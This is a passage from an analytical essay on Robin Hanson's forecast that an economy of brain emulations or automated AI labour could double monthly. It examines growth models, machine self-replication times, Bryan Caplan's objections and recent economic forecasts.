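The slowdown is at least as strong evidence against continuous acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that De Long's figures fit an accelerating curve over the long run, but that growth fell well behind that curve in the twentieth century and has slowed over the last 50 years. World output has doubled about three times since the mid-1960s, and in earlier periods growth was generally faster after three doublings. Growth would already have to be about 9% a year for a smooth curve with Roodman's B to reach infinity in 2047.

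One likely cause of the slowdown is that people in rich countries have fewer children, so more output no longer brings more people and more ideas. AI Impacts notes that machines able to replace human labour could remove this limit. If so, the slowdown is weaker evidence about an economy that can build its workers than about one that depends on human workers.

Productivity may be slowing for another reason. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, has grown by a roughly steady amount each year in the United States since about 1930, rather than by the steady percentage economists usually assume. Its percentage growth rate has therefore kept falling, from 2.5% in 1947 to about 1% sixty years later. The same pattern fits most of the 23 countries in the study. A growth mode in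 Hanson's sense has a constant percentage rate, and productivity in the leading industrial economy doesn't seem to have had one for 90 years. However, the yearly gain jumped in the 1930s, so additive growth within an era is compatible with sudden changes between eras. Neither an additive nor a constant-percentage model could have forecast that jump from earlier data.

### Can past eras predict a new kind of jump?

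*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2023 restatement, rejects the whole method. It argues that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction, people would work out what the explosion would do before deciding whether any economic trend was relevant, rather than consult the lengths of past economic eras. The post argues that reliable predictions about AI likewise come from understanding causes, and that Hanson has no rule for when a trend applies.

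Hanson evidently replied in a comment under the post that his critic finds the historical estimate arbitrary but can "offer no other basis for estimating such rates". In effect, he defends the pattern as a weak clue when there are few others. The critic responds that simple designs for extremely capable AI probably exist, and that there is no reason to think the path to them is long. This is a reason to expect something drastic, but it doesn't provide a growth rate.

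The novelty of the cause is a weaker objection than it first appears, because farming was as new to hunters as ems would be to us, and in the CES model the two speed-ups in human history were still within a factor of two of each other. Hanson adds that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic to people living before them. This is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast for sounding absurd, though most absurd-sounding forecasts are wrong. The bomb example still shows that a known mechanism should count for more than a trend, so the forecast of monthly doubling would be much stronger if someone could show how an economy might physically grow that fast.

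## Could factories and artificial workers double an economy in a month?

Hanson writes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but nobody can double the number of skilled workers that fast. If a workshop buys ten more lathes and hires no more machinists, most of the new lathes stand idle. Each addition of capital therefore adds less output than the last, and growth depends on better ideas.

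*Brain Emulation Economies* treats industry's shortage of skilled workers as the latest in a series, after foragers ran short of new food sources and farmers ran short of good land. If factories can make workers as well as machines, labour and capital grow together, and returns stop diminishing for as long as land and raw materials stay plentiful.

Economists call the result an AK model:

growth rate = s × A

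Here A is how much a unit of capital (now including workers) produces in a year, and s is the share of output that goes into making more capital. An economy can grow this way without new ideas.

For output to double every month, s × A has to be about 8.3, which means the economy must add about 2.3% to its stock of machines and workers every day. The world's annual output is now worth roughly a third of its buildings, machines and roads, so A would have to rise about 25-fold even if ems reinvested everything. Running machines around the clock instead of forty hours a week would raise A about fourfold. Ems could also do without most houses and offices. The rest of the increase would have to come from much faster production.

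Hanson expects ems to have enormous room to grow before natural resources matter much. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 170,000, which is about 13 doublings more. If growth comes mainly from more machines of the same kind, energy use should rise about as fast as output, so an economy that doubled monthly would need all of that sunlight after 13 months. That is enough time for the seven to ten doublings of a typical era, but the economy could not keep doubling monthly for two years unless ems became far more efficient or left the planet.

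Faster minds do much less for growth in Hanson's account. They would cost more to run and would speed up only part of innovation. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that most innovation comes from outside formal research and that some fields have to wait for physical processes. An hour-long furnace run would feel like six weeks to a kilo-em engineer, but the furnace would still produce only one batch an hour. The economist Philip Trammell similarly argues in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that engineers can make only so much progress on an assembly line in five minutes, however many a firm sends.

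### Hanson's growth model

Hanson first put numbers on artificial labour in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 1998 that he revised in 2001. It covers any machine that can replace human workers, with brain emulation as one route. Output depends on four things:

Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>

In this formula A is the general level of technology, L is labour (human or machine), M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. Each exponent gives the percentage rise in output when that input rises by 1%. While machine workers are too expensive to build, labour grows only as fast as the human population. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep building them until they earn no more than ordinary computers do. If a is the growth rate of technology, h that of the population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall, the economy's growth rate is:

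- before machine workers: (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)
- after: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year. The second gives 45% a year, a doubling time of about 18 months.

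Most of that jump comes from falling computer prices. If prices stay constant, the second formula gives only 4.3% and the first gives 2.9%, so manufacturing workers raises growth by about half. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson also attributed no more than a doubling or quadrupling of the growth rate to producing workers quickly, and the rest to cheaper and better computers. His later posts put much more weight on producing workers.

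The result changed because Hanson dropped his assumption of diminishing returns, which he had made so that growth would settle at a steady rate. In the growth model, the exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. In an AK model, they add up to 1. As the sum approaches 1, the second formula's denominator approaches zero and growth rises sharply. Hanson reports that raising all the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Doubling in a month would require a sum of about 0.99 with his other numbers unchanged.

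Hanson also assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows, so that readers won't suspect a dramatic result comes from some peculiar feature of the model. When he lets technology improve with production experience instead, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. He takes this as a sign that his main result is conservative, but it also means the answer depends on differences in this exponent that are far too small to measure.

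Hanson assumes that new capital is available the instant someone pays for it and that nothing ever wears out. Both assumptions favor fast growth. They matter little when an economy doubles every 16 years but a great deal when it doubles every month, because the economy would be eight times larger by the time a three-month building project was finished. Hanson also considers a case in which some jobs remain exclusively human. With a human share of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

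### How fast can machines copy themselves?

The book's estimate based on real factories comes much closer to a month. It uses self-replication time, which is how long a set of machines needs to produce a mass of machines equivalent to itself. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, Hanson puts this at roughly one to three months for today's machine shops and factories. He also mentions designs from two or three decades earlier for systems that might copy themselves almost completely in six to twelve months.

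His other example is a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. In the passage quoted by Caplan, Hanson reasons that the printer could copy itself in a week if making the other half took no longer, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. He concludes that present technology could replicate itself in a few weeks to a few months.

The range of one to three months leans towards the faster examples. It leaves out the time other firms need to produce the steel, electricity and control chips that a machine shop buys. The designs for nearly complete self-replication are closer to a whole economy, and they take six to twelve months. But today's manufacturers have little reason to hurry. When money earns 5% a year, finishing a machine a month sooner is worth less than half a percent of its price. If capital doubled every month, engineers would accept much higher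 costs to save a few days.

The economy doubles in the time its machines take to copy themselves only if the machines make nothing else. The table shows how the doubling time changes when the economy reinvests less, assuming that new machines start work at the end of each round of copying and that none wear out.

| Share of output reinvested | Copying takes 1 month | Copying takes 3 months | Copying takes 12 months |
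|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
| Half | 1.7 months | 5.1 months | 21 months |
| A quarter | 3.1 months | 9.3 months | 37 months |

The world now invests about a quarter of its output. Ems would live near subsistence and consume few luxuries, but they would need power. Hanson expects them to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware, which suggests that an em economy would invest closer to half of its output than all of it. If it invested half, the machine-shop estimate gives a doubling time of about two to five months. Wear would lengthen this further, and Hanson expects em capital to be less durable than ours.

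Now suppose the printer needs one more part, which takes a year to make. If the printer has to make this part itself, copying takes just over a year, however quickly it makes everything else.

A whole economy can do better by starting many of the slow parts at once. Suppose its machines would double every month without the slow part, and all output is reinvested. If the part makes up 1% of a machine's cost and must be paid for a year in advance, the doubling time rises only to 1.9 months. At that rate money multiplies about 87-fold in a year, so paying 1% of the cost a year early nearly doubles the cost of the machine. If the part makes up 10% of the cost, the doubling time is 2.8 months. Even if half the cost had to be paid two years ahead, as it might be if ems ran on chips from plants that take that long to build, the economy would double in under seven months.

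A part that takes a long time to make slows growth much more when nobody can start making more of them at once. If the part comes only from a device that takes a year to copy itself, the number of devices can at most double each year. Once all the devices are working at full capacity, the rest of the economy can't grow faster than that either. A commenter under Hanson's post imagines a factory that clones itself whenever a human pushes a button. Growth in the number of factories eventually depends on how many humans are free to push buttons.

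Long delays alone would therefore lengthen the doubling time from a month to several months. The economy would take a year or more to double only if some input could not be expanded quickly at any price.

### The dispute with Bryan Caplan

Caplan thinks there are hundreds of such obstacles. He grants that the printer argument has "superficial appeal", but says something as simple as zoning could stop this kind of growth. He expects Hanson to reply that the em economy will start wherever the rules are friendliest, but says even those places have plenty of regulation, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. He also expects shortages of key resources and locations, and says that if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He gives monthly doubling a near-zero prior probability, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's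 growth rate.

Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, but people eventually overcame them. They would have a strong incentive to do so again, because a city or nation that removed its obstacles might quickly dominate the world. He suspects that in 1850 Caplan would have considered manned flight very unlikely.

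The incentive is as large as Hanson suggests. A city with a thousandth of world output that doubled every month would match the rest of the world in about ten months, so one permissive government might be enough. But the city would need its own mines, power stations and chip plants, or suppliers elsewhere that could expand just as fast. Modern supply chains run through dozens of countries, each with its own rules.

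Caplan answers that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. Even if ems arrive, he considers one in a million a "generous" estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, and he predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. He thinks Hanson is mechanically applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never designed for.

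In a shorter post that June, Caplan went further and wrote that the world economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, asked in a comment which piece of infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. Apart from zoning, Caplan mostly names general kinds of bottleneck. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reads Caplan as accepting that standard models can predict far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. If so, Hanson and Caplan disagree about how far to trust those models outside the conditions economists have observed.

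Caplan makes a good point about acceleration. A six-month wait for a building permit is a nuisance today, but an economy doubling monthly would grow 64-fold in that time. Governments would have to make decisions faster as well as change their rules. Still, his probability of one in a million is far too low. It implies that almost certainly no society would ever overcome the obstacles, despite the rewards, and it is based mainly on the observation that almost all fantastic claims are false. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan himself says that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, which could leave as many as one in twenty that don't.

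Caplan does not seem to have changed his mind since. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He pays Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world product reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise he receives $1,000, so the bet makes sense for him only if he puts the combined chance of these outcomes below one in six. Reaching four times the 2024 level would take growth of 7.2% a year.

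The bet counts production that serves no human, such as AI systems building things in outer space. A commenter under Caplan's first review raised a similar issue about ems, asking what they would produce and for whom. Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they need to subsist: computers, energy, cooling and buildings. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that almost all studies of AI and growth look at productivity and rarely consider what the extra output is for. An economy of machines that build machines could double every month without benefiting anyone else much, although the humans who owned it would still be rich on paper.

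### What carries over to other AI

Little of the factory argument depends on brain scans. In a comment that appears to be his, Hanson says it applies to both ems and other AI, but only after machines have displaced nearly all human workers. Ems can, by definition, do the mental work of humans. Other AI might not be able to do all of it, and both kinds need robots for physical work.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains why gaps in automation matter in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Most tasks complement one another, so the economy resembles a chain only as strong as its weakest link. If 5% of all work still needed humans, in fixed proportion to the rest, output could grow only 20-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, even if every human moved into that work. In Hanson's 2001 model, plentiful machine labour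 can make up for scarce human labour, so such gaps limit growth much less. Jones thinks growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

People who expect much faster growth are unimpressed by such models. Coey writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing about the weak-links model Jones developed with Christopher Tonetti is particularly "AI", and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about the effects, since both assumed that ems existed.

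Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI abilities are exploding but call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline. Moll has staked money on slower growth in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), whose terms give four-to-one odds against US output per person rising by 15% in a single year before the end of 2033. Even at the 15% rate the other side is betting on, output per person would take about five years to double.

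Forecasts for an economy that has already automated its labour are much faster. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find it plausible that AI could make growth about ten times as fast as it is now if it can replace human labour broadly. But they think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. In 2025 they expected an economy with automated labour to double every year or two. In a survey of growth theory, Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek conclude that growth need no longer be limited by the human population once machines can do all the work of making more machines. The theory does not determine how fast the economy would grow, because that depends on how quickly real machines can copy themselves.

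*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that speed from what a robot could earn. A robot with a 200% annual return pays for itself in less than six months, and if its owner reinvests the earnings in more robots, their number doubles about every four months. The paper calls this a soft lower bound on growth, since investors could also put in money from elsewhere. It cites duckweed, a plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours, as evidence that much faster copying is physically possible, but duckweed does not have to make computer chips.

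Present robots are far from this. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) classes humanoid robot production as direct manufacturing, because the robots do not reproduce themselves. Their number would have to grow by 73.5% a year, doubling every 15 months for 25 years, to match the human population by 2050.

The fastest recent estimate is from Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who describe three stages in *The industrial explosion*. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then build more robot factories without human labour, and nanotechnology eventually follows. They think the amount of physical labour could double in days by the end.

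A doubling time of one month falls between the robot estimate and the estimate for this final stage, so recent work allows for Hanson's figure, but only after machines have spent time improving the factories that make them. Hanson's transition leaves about five years for this, which kilo-ems would experience as 5,000 years of engineering. They would still have to wait for each new factory to be built before testing it.
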